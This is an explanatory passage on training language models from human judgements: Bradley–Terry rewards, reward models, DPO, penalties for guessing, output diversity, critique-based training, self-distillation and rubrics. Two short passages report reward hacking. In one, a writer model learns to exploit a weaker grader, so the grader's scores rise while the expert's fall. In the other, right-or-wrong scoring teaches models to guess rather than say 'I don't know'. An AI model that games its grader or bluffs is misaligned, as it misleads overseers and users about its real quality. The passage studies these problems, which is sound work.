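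Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He thinks that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the standard training methods still work on less verifiable tasks but take longer. The reward for such tasks usually has to come from people's judgements.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

An employee who reads two drafts can often tell which is better without being able to score either. Researchers usually turn such choices into rewards with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives only the probability of each choice, because different readers, or the same reader on different days, may choose differently.

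The Bradley–Terry model follows from an assumption about odds, meaning the probability of one result divided by the probability of the other. If readers prefer draft A to draft B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the model assumes that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Because the odds multiply, their logarithms add. Now choose any draft as a reference, and define the reward r of every draft as the logarithm of its odds against the reference. The logarithm of the odds of A over B is then the difference between their rewards, and converting odds to a probability gives

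P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2, the difference is 1. The odds that a reader prefers A are then e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73%.

This is the same softmax, applied to two rewards instead of three category scores, so a comparison is a two-class classification with the preferred draft as the label. If the employee chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes A's reward up and B's down by 0.27 each. If the employee chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes B's reward up and A's down by 0.73 each.

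The assumption about odds can fail. Readers might prefer A to B because A is warmer, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C is more precise. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. A 60% preference for A can mean either that all readers are nearly indifferent or that two groups strongly disagree, and the model assigns the same rewards in both cases.

### Reward models

A reward model predicts rewards for outputs that nobody has compared. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer, so it produces a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. During training, it scores both drafts in each comparison, and the training program adjusts its weights to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss. A ranking of four drafts supplies six comparisons. After training, the model can score a single new draft.

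Developers use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. They can instead have the original model write several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling, and it doesn't change the model.

Reward models can also learn from other forms of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trained them on six types of simulated feedback and tested them in ten reinforcement learning environments. It found that the various types can produce strong reward models. Because the feedback was simulated, the result doesn't show how well the types would work with tired or inconsistent annotators.

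Open-ended requests are a harder test, because several responses may be equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to 50 such requests. They compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models and from language models acting as judges. The correlations were lower among responses of similar quality and among those on which the annotators disagreed. Part of the drop among similar responses is a statistical effect, because there is less variation to predict and the correlation would fall even if the reward models' errors were no larger. But a shop choosing between two decent drafts needs a reward model that works on similar responses.

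### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Because a reward model only estimates what people prefer, training hard against it can produce outputs that it overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave an output and p is the probability now, training tries to raise the average of

r − β ln(p/p₀)

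where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum this quantity must be the same for every output, since otherwise moving a little probability from an output with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise the average. Calling the common value c and rearranging gives

r = β ln(p/p₀) + c

So the rewards can be calculated from the trained model's own probabilities, apart from the constant c. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so c cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β ln(p/p₀) and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

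Suppose the starting model gives drafts A and B a probability of 0.02 each, an employee prefers A, and β is 1. Before training, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. If training moves the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.01, the difference in implied rewards is ln 1.5 − ln 0.5, or about 1.10, and A's chance rises to 75%.

DPO is simpler to run, but it trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, including any mistakes in them. A reward model can reduce the effect of some of those mistakes, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, but it also passes on its own errors.

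### Better does not mean acceptable

Suppose one draft promises the customer twice the refund the shop owes, and the other makes the same promise and also insults the customer. The employee prefers the first, so training raises its reward relative to the second, but the shop would not want to send either. The probability of preferring the higher-scoring draft is 73% whether the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2 or 101.2 and 100.2, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine the reward above which drafts are acceptable.

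In DPO, the same gap affects what the model writes. In the example above, probabilities of 0.015 for A and 0.005 for B would give the same loss as 0.03 and 0.01, because their ratio is the same. Training can therefore make the preferred draft less likely than it was before, provided the other draft's probability falls by a larger proportion. The lost probability goes to drafts that nobody compared, which may be better or worse.

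A pass mark on one of the drafts would supply the missing information. The shop could also choose one reply it considers barely acceptable and include it in many of the comparisons. Drafts with a higher reward than that reply would then count as acceptable. Another training method, KTO, uses a label of desirable or undesirable on each output instead of comparisons.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Pass marks reward guessing when the model is unsure of a fact. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so always guessing gives the highest expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may score lower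 than a fair response containing invented facts.

Giving credit only for right answers during training teaches the model to guess. Suppose it answers a question about a delivery date four times, with one right guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives +0.75 for the right guess and −0.25 for each of the others, so training discourages the honest "I don't know" as much as a wrong guess.

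Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers of t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, a guess earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0, the score for "I don't know", only when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper's text gives 2. With a penalty of 3, the four answers about the delivery date earn 1, −3, −3 and 0, which become +2.25, −1.75, −1.75 and +1.25 after subtracting the mean. "I don't know" now gets a push upwards. The lucky guess gets a bigger one, but if the model's guesses are right only a third of the time, guessing loses 1.67 points on average.

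The right threshold depends on how much mistakes cost. If a wrong promise costs the shop nine times as much as a correct reply saves, the model should pass the email to a colleague unless its confidence is at least 90%. Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the threshold, because a model needs that information to be appropriately cautious. They also want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, since a few separate tests for invented facts would have little influence beside the many that reward guessing.

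### Whether training narrows the range of outputs

Training on a demonstration lowers the probability of every alternative, so supervised fine-tuning might make a model's outputs more alike. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and used Self-BLEU to measure how much its responses to the same request overlapped in words and phrases. Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and higher values mean more overlap. A language model also rated the quality of the responses from 0 to 5.

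Repetition rose for all six models on short instructions and for five of them on stories. The exception was Qwen-3-8B, whose developers had already trained it beyond pretraining, and which kept trying to reason step by step instead of simply continuing the story. The results for Mistral-12B on short instructions are typical of the pattern, and they include two alternative losses:

| Fine-tuning of Mistral-12B | Repetition (Self-BLEU) | Quality |
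|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Some of the variety that fine-tuning removed was presumably bad writing, since quality rose. The λ-PR results also show that a model that writes badly can easily produce varied text. But training with TOFU, the loss that Klypa and Cherednichenko designed, produced less than half as much repetition as training with cross-entropy, at nearly the same quality, so much of the narrowing is avoidable.

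TOFU changes cross-entropy in two ways. It calculates the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, in which a token at 0.8 with one alternative at 0.2 might count as 0.94. This weakens the training signal before the real probability gets close to 1. TOFU also gives more weight to demonstrated tokens to which the model gave a low probability, so rarer phrasings in the demonstrations have more influence.

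Variety also matters for later reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same result. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on mathematics with several losses, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. Their own loss encourages variety only at tokens where the model treats several continuations as plausible. Compared with cross-entropy, it reduced Self-BLEU, a measure of repetition, from 43.1 to 35.6 and raised the average score on eight mathematics tests after reinforcement learning from 35.7 to 37.7. Another loss, GEM, also reduced Self-BLEU, to 38.5, but the final score was only 32.7. Chen and colleagues attribute this to GEM encouraging variety everywhere, even at tokens where only one continuation is right.

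Reinforcement learning can itself narrow the range of a model's replies. Even when all valid replies get the same pass mark, training favours those that are already more common. If a model opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Thank you" 30%, which both always pass, and with something rude 10% of the time, which always fails, the average pushes on the three scores are +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09. "Sorry" therefore extends its lead over "Thank you".

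Training on rewards fitted to comparisons can turn a modest preference among readers into a much larger difference in how often a model gives each reply. If the first of two replies has a reward 0.5 higher than the second, 62% of readers prefer the first. In the formula behind DPO, the best possible model multiplies the odds between the two replies by e^(0.5/β), which is e⁵, or about 148, if β is 0.1. Two replies that were equally common before training would end up at 148 to 1, even though 38% of readers preferred the one that almost disappeared. Real training stops short of this optimum, but there is evidence that it moves in the same direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback left outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning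 did.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

A wider concern is that different companies' models give much the same outputs. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, collecting 50 responses per model to each request. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar two embeddings were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

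In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed two main groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Jiang and colleagues call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that it could make human thought more uniform in the long run.

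Schaeffer and colleagues checked the metaphor example with new responses from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and with 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 models. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the original ones. Weaving appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, so it was hardly a second centre. The rest made many rarer comparisons, such as to a thief, a glacier or a candle. Of the twelve topics tested, time produced the least varied responses from individual models, which made it an unusually favourable example.

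The similarity figures are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of responses as a reference, and these had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. But such pairs usually answer different requests, and any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified these pairs by grouping the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each response. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can therefore easily score above 0.7.

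Of these different-idea pairs, 32% were above 0.8 with the first method and 20% with the second. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. The remaining gap is a factor of about two to three, but it doesn't directly measure excess sameness. A varied group of people would sometimes have the same idea too, so the different-idea pairs set too strict a standard. But these pairs all come from models, and a shared writing style may make them more alike than different ideas from different people would be.

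The two papers also differ on remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding from the min-p result that more general solutions were needed in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is no evidence about others, and that a reanalysis of human ratings that min-p's developers collected found no gain in variety from min-p. A more cautiously worded version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls training one part of a broader approach and describes the random pairs as a guide to the scale, without claiming they are a matched baseline.

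Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as telling the model to avoid whatever most models would write, and all five increased the spread of the embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses whose idea the labelling model could identify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of responses with no identifiable idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. No one tested whether the reworded prompts produced good metaphors.

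The papers agree that the responses are concentrated. One metaphor dominates both sets, and the newer models' responses had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. Neither paper shows that models' responses are less varied than people's, and people have also long compared time to a river. For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three of the requests, but they left the submissions out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

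## Written comments and corrected drafts

An employee who gives a draft reply 4 points out of 10 usually knows why. Suppose the model writes to the customer who paid twice for delivery, "We have refunded the second charge. It happened because you clicked the button twice." The employee comments, "The refund is right, but you blame the customer." The score doesn't include either part of this comment. If the mean score for the group of drafts is 6, training applies this draft's difference from the mean, −2, to every token in it. This makes the correct refund less likely along with the accusation. Other drafts with correct refunds may score well and reverse this, but that takes many drafts.

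The employee's comment is a critique, which describes what is wrong with an output or how to improve it. The employee could also have made an edit, a corrected version of the model's output, by changing the second sentence to "It happened because of a fault in our checkout." An edit shows exactly which words to change, but it is only one of many valid corrections and doesn't give a reason for the change. A model trained on this edit could learn to stop blaming customers or to start blaming the checkout. The critique applies to any draft that blames the customer, but the model has to work out which words to change.

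Developers can use an edited reply in the training methods already described, either as a demonstration or as the preferred reply in a comparison with the original. The comparison focuses training on the change. DPO uses the difference between the two replies' values of ln(p/p₀), each of which is a sum over tokens. The replies are identical up to "It happened because", so those terms cancel and DPO does not directly train the model on the refund sentence. Supervised fine-tuning on the edited reply would raise the probability of every token in it.

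Critiques need more interpretation, and their quality varies. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) draws on research on human learners. Some of that research divides useful feedback into the goal, the learner's current performance and the next step. The employee's comment covers current performance and implies the goal, but suggests no next step. Feedback can also worsen people's performance, as it did in 38% of cases in a 1996 analysis by Kluger and DeNisi that the paper cites.

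A language model can often act on a critique immediately. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested this on questions that models trained only on scores had failed in all four attempts. It used three kinds of critique: a statement that the answer was right or wrong, the same statement with the correct final answer, and a step-by-step assessment written by a model. All three led to some successful revisions. But a critique in the prompt affects only the current output. Three kinds of training can extend its effect to later outputs.

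### Rewriting and imitating

The most direct method, which Scheurer and colleagues used in 2023, turns critiques into demonstrations:

1. The model drafts a reply to an email.
2. An employee writes a critique of the draft.
3. The model reads the email, the draft and the critique, and writes a new version.
4. If the new version is better, the developers fine-tune the model to produce it from the email alone.

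The last step removes the critique from the prompt, so the model learns to write the improved reply on its first attempt.

This method discards rewrites that are no better than the original, just as fine-tuning on passing outputs discards failed ones. It also treats every token of a successful rewrite equally as a training target, including wording unrelated to the critique.

### Predicting the critique

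Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train the model to predict the critic's comments. The model's input is the email, its own draft and a request for a critique. Each token of the actual critique, "The refund is right, but you blame the customer", serves as a label, as in supervised fine-tuning. Training multiplies the resulting loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The added loss is computed on the critique's tokens, not the draft's.

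Song and colleagues suggest that learning to criticise may improve a model's writing because the model uses the same weights for both tasks, and because critiques provide information when rewards are scarce. If one draft in 100 succeeds, a model that learns only from rewards needs on the order of 100 drafts to estimate reliably how to change even one aspect of its behaviour, whereas a critic can comment usefully on every draft. Their mathematical analysis supports this explanation, but it uses a much simplified model, so it doesn't show that the explanation holds for real networks.

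A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own drafts when no critic is available. Song and colleagues let it do so for up to five rounds on logic puzzles and mathematics. Its answers improved, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### The model as its own teacher

A model that has read a critique usually writes better than the same model without it, so it can act as a teacher. Researchers call this self-distillation. In Song and colleagues' version, the teacher writes a new reply, and training pushes the model's weights along

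(reward of rewrite − mean reward of first drafts) × slope of ln p(rewrite)

where p(rewrite) is the probability the model gives the rewrite when it sees only the email. Suppose one of four first drafts passes and all four rewrites pass. Subtracting the rewrites' own mean reward would leave four zeros. Subtracting the first drafts' mean of 0.25 gives +0.75 for each rewrite. A rewrite that failed would get −0.25, so failures now count too.

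The formula leaves out a correction for the fact that the rewrites come from a model that has read the critique. The exact calculation would multiply each rewrite's contribution to the update by the rewrite's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, this ratio is about 1 in 28,500. Such extreme ratios make training unstable, and Song and colleagues got better results without the correction, even though omitting it biases the updates.

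They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using critiques from a Qwen model with 235 billion. They compared this with two versions of GRPO, a standard method that subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. One version used only rewards on first drafts, and the other also let the model read a critique and try again. All scores below are for first drafts written without a critique.

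| Test | Before training | GRPO, rewards only | GRPO with critiques | Predicting critiques | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 88.0% | 80.2% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 56.7% | 54.8% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.40 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.39 | 6.71 |

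Letting GRPO see the critiques made little difference on most tests. The model learned to revise after a critique, but its first drafts didn't get much better. On another puzzle, however, GRPO with critiques did almost as well as the two new methods. Self-distillation did worse when the critiques indicated only whether the answer was correct. Since the critic was about thirty times the size of the writer, some of the gain may come from knowledge that the writer lacked. The story and writing scores come from AI judges.

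### Feedback on every token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the rewrite. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), keeps the original draft and runs the model over it a second time with the feedback in the prompt. At each position in the draft, let p be the model's probabilities for the next token without the feedback and q its probabilities with it. Training minimises the sum, over all positions, of

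KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

where Σ adds up the possible next tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training treats q as fixed, so that p moves towards q and the teacher doesn't drift towards ignoring the feedback.

How training changes a token's probability depends on the token's advantage, ln(q/p), where p is its probability without the critique and q is its probability with it. Suppose that after "It happened because" the model gives "you" a probability of 0.6, "of" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.2. With the critique, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The advantage is −1.79 for "you" and +1.25 for "of". In the refund sentence, the critique hardly changes the probabilities, so the advantages are close to 0. With GRPO, every token in the draft would have had the same advantage. SDPO can also make "of" more likely, even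 though it wasn't in the draft.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model, Qwen3-8B, used a range ending at n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model processed its answer again with this feedback but no corrected program, its probabilities changed mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range.

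They then trained the same model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful rewrites reached 42.7%.

Part of this gain comes from the model's own correct solutions, which the teacher also saw when the model had solved the problem in another attempt. In a shorter run, error messages alone led to 39.9% accuracy, the model's own solutions alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. Adding the original attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the result to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stick to that attempt. SDPO depends on the model understanding the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

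### Where self-distillation fails

In the LiveCodeBench comparison, Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 problems, holding back only half of the tests for each one. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and evaluation. On unseen problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of three models by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9. The original result therefore shows that a model trained with SDPO learns quickly on the problems it practises, but not that it becomes better at programming. Even on the practised problems, GRPO overtook SDPO for two of the three models when training ran longer.

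SDPO could also damage other skills. When Adhinarta and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on one of four science subjects, the model's average accuracy in the other subjects and in using software tools fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. Training on tool use reversed the pattern, though the changes were small. Hübotter and colleagues had found that training on programming lowered average scores on general tests by only 1.1 points with SDPO and 1.7 with GRPO. The damage therefore depends on what the model practises and which skills the tests cover.

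One likely cause is that the teacher has information the model won't have later. Suppose an employee comments, "Say that the parcel arrives on Tuesday." The teacher then gives "Tuesday" a high probability, and training pushes the model to write "Tuesday" in reply to similar emails, although those emails contain no arrival date. The comment "You blame the customer" is safer because the model can apply it using only the email and its own draft.

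The teacher may also make little use of its extra information. In a related method, on-policy self-distillation, the teacher receives a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Adhinarta and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length before answering or answer directly. With the teacher in reasoning mode and given the correct solution, the model's accuracy when answering directly rose from 19.3% to 33.1%. But accuracy rose to 33.2% when the teacher received the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when it received no solution. With the teacher's reasoning mode off, accuracy stayed at about 19% to 20% in all three cases. The model had mostly learned to reason at length from a teacher that did so. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also found gains from a reasoning teacher with or without the solution.

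Self-distillation can worsen the performance of models that already reason at length. A teacher that knows the answer is unlikely to write "wait" or "perhaps", so training makes such words less common. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing expressions of uncertainty can substantially reduce accuracy, even when all the training examples are correct. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also found that token-level feedback can impair a model's search for a solution. Research cited in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) suggests that finding a mistake may itself require reasoning, but in SDPO the teacher only recalculates probabilities for an existing draft, without first reasoning about it.

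Even a better teacher can make the model worse for a while, as Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. Suppose there are three possible replies, and training moves the model a tenth of the way towards the teacher on a logarithmic scale:

| Reply | Reward | Model's probability | Teacher's probability | Model after the step |
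|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.505, but the training step lowers the model's from 0.40 to 0.38. The teacher almost never gives the fair reply, so training makes that reply much less likely, and most of the lost probability goes to the bad reply. Agrawal and colleagues also show that judging each token separately can miss the effects of early choices. For example, an opening that asks what the customer did wrong makes blame likely later, but SDPO changes the blaming words without tracing them back to the opening. Their alternative, DistIL, uses cross-entropy on the teacher's probabilities and passes later disagreements back to earlier tokens. It outperformed SDPO in science, programming and mathematics.

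Adhinarta and colleagues tested only two methods, on tasks with checkable answers. Their results don't cover critiques of tone or Song and colleagues' method, which rewards each rewrite for its quality rather than for agreeing with the teacher. As a precaution, a shop can test the model on kinds of email that weren't in the training data.

### How much expert judgement critiques save

Critiques can also train the model that does the grading. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks that experts can judge well but not often enough to supply every reward. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. A weaker model graded the outputs during training and learned from assessments that an expert periodically wrote. Without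 these updates, the model being trained eventually learns to produce outputs that the grader overrates, so the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's fall.

The "expert" was a stronger Claude model standing in for a person. Ye and Benton first trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judged outputs. They then measured how much of the resulting improvement they could achieve with fewer judged outputs.

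| Use of the expert's assessments | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only to decide when to stop training | 8% of the improvement | 39% |
| In the grader's prompt, as criteria or examples | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| To fine-tune the grader | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

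Fine-tuning the grader clearly worked best. For the research plans, adding assessments to its prompt worked no better than leaving the grader unchanged.

On the story task, Ye and Benton also compared graders that learned from the expert's comments, scores, or both. The grader given only comments did as well as the one given both, recovering about 80% of the improvement from an initial 3,000 assessments. The grader trained only on scores started with about 20,000 assessments, but the writer learned to exploit it within 200 training steps after every update. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, because the first two graders wrote out an assessment before scoring, while the third gave only a number. The study also covers just two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

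The HelpSteer3 analysis in *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* seems to conflict with Ye and Benton's result, since one annotator's choice predicted the majority's almost as well without the written explanation. But that analysis used feedback to predict the majority's choice between the same two drafts, whereas Ye and Benton's grader had to judge new drafts throughout training. Suppose an annotator prefers draft A because draft B blames the customer. Knowing the reason adds little to knowing the choice if the goal is to predict whether most people prefer A to B, but it helps in grading a new draft, C, where the choice alone may not.

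The HelpSteer3 analysis may also underestimate the value of the explanations. The majority's choice contains at most one bit of information, so little remains to be predicted once one annotator's choice is known. The researchers also reduced each explanation to a list of 384 numbers and gave it to a simple classifier, which could easily miss details. A separate check suggested that the comments indicate how to improve a response. Differences between the comments on two responses pointed slightly in the same direction as differences between the responses, with an average similarity of 0.07, compared with 0 when the researchers shuffled the comments. The effect appeared in all four subject areas.

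### Critiques applied too widely

People who write critiques rarely specify which cases they apply to. An employee might comment "Leave out the apology" on a model's reply to a customer who only asked about opening hours. If the model then stops apologising altogether, it will also leave out the apology when a customer has been charged twice.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this problem with 100 instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Their method, C3PO, trains the model on three groups of requests. GPT-4 writes the first two groups to suit the instruction, and the third is a fixed sample from a public dataset. For the shop's comment, the groups might be:

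- simple questions, where the model should leave out the apology
- complaints, which are similar emails where it should still apologise
- unrelated requests, such as writing a product description

For the first group, the model writes an answer and revises it to follow the instruction, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision. For the other two groups, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on its original answers, so that its behaviour there changes as little as possible.

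Stephan and colleagues measured how much better the model followed each instruction where it applied, and how much its behaviour changed where it didn't. Both scores are out of 1, and ideally the first is high and the second is low.

| Method | Change where the instruction applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
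| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on revised answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt in the first row already told the model to apply the instruction only where relevant. C3PO reduced compliance somewhat but also greatly reduced unwanted changes. A stricter constraint, which made the model match all its original probabilities on the other requests, made it much worse at following the instruction where it applied. C3PO's boundaries come from GPT-4's guesses about what the person meant, so an employee should check a few of them.

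Self-distillation has a similar problem at the level of tokens. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that it can reward stock phrases as much as useful content. In one programming answer, "To solve this problem efficiently" got about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. Likewise, after a comment that a reply was cold, a model might learn to thank every customer for their patience. Their correction, CREDIT, recalculates the teacher's probability for each token with an unrelated problem in place of the real one, then subtracts a tenth of that probability's logarithm from the token's reward. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this raises rewards, and tokens that would fit any problem gain the least. CREDIT had the best overall results across programming, science and tool use, though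 its advantage was small where SDPO already worked well.

### Wrong critiques and the cost of good ones

An employee who misremembers the refund policy might comment, "We never refund delivery charges," and a model that follows instructions well will rewrite the reply to match. If a method judges the rewrite, checking it against the shop's actual policy can catch the mistake, as long as the check doesn't rely on the same employee's memory. SDPO's objective has no such check, because it moves the model towards whatever the feedback makes more likely. A model trained to predict critiques learns to repeat the false objection.

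AI critics are cheaper than human ones but can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), notes that self-correction gets worse in such cases, and that several models with the same biases may just agree with one another. Error messages from software avoid this problem, but a model can still misidentify the cause of an accurately reported error. When a system saves critiques for later use, one bad critique can affect many tasks.

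Good critiques also take time. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the expert wrote an assessment of every output it judged, even when training used only the score, so 20 times fewer outputs meant roughly 20 times less work. But people can often score a draft without writing anything. If a score takes one minute and a critique takes ten, using critiques halves the total time when it requires 20 times fewer judgements, but more than triples it when it requires only 3 times fewer. Ye and Benton also tried to pick the most informative outputs for comment, selecting those on which the grader's scores varied most or differed most from the expert's, but neither method worked better than choosing at random.

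## Scoring separate qualities with rubrics

Suppose the model drafts two replies to the customer who paid twice for delivery. One promises the right refund but blames the customer, and the other is friendly but promises only half the money. An employee might give each reply 5 points out of 10. Training would then treat them alike, although they need different corrections, and someone reading the scores later couldn't tell which fault each one reflects.

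Longer outputs make the problem worse because they can have several faults. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) cites research showing that people struggle to compare such outputs reliably. If one report contains a wrong figure and another rambles, a reader's choice between them depends on which fault the reader notices or minds more.

### Separate ratings and marked passages

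One remedy is to rate each quality separately. The reply that blames the customer might get 9 for accuracy and 2 for courtesy, while the friendly one might get 2 for accuracy and 9 for courtesy. The shop can then see what to fix in each reply and decide how much each quality counts.

Scoring qualities separately only works if raters judge each one separately. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how experts and crowd workers rated summaries on four criteria, including coherence and fluency. The experts' most common score varied from one criterion to another. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, and their ratings didn't track the experts' on any of them, so their four ratings contain little more than one overall impression.

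Ratings also don't show where in an output the fault lies. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* proposes identifying which part of an output has which type of problem. An employee would mark as discourteous the sentence that accuses the customer and leave the refund sentence unmarked. A penalty on the marked sentence can then make it less likely without affecting the refund. Editing would also locate the fault, but marking doesn't require the employee to write anything better.

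The same idea works for pictures. Suppose the shop asks a model for "a red kettle on a wooden table" and gets a blue kettle with two spouts. Under the scheme in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), an annotator places points on the extra spout to mark it as implausible, and on the kettle to mark it as not matching the request. Each point stands for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, or about 0.8% of a square image's area, so a few points can cover most faults. The annotator then marks "red" as the word the picture doesn't match, and rates plausibility, match with the request, aesthetics and overall quality on a five-point scale.

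### From ratings to checklists

Even when accuracy has its own score, each rater has to decide what a 6 means. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of detail for judging outputs, adapted from educational assessment. A holistic judgement gives one score for everything, an analytic one gives a score for each quality, and an atomic one consists of yes-or-no questions about whether the output does something, without rating how well it does it.

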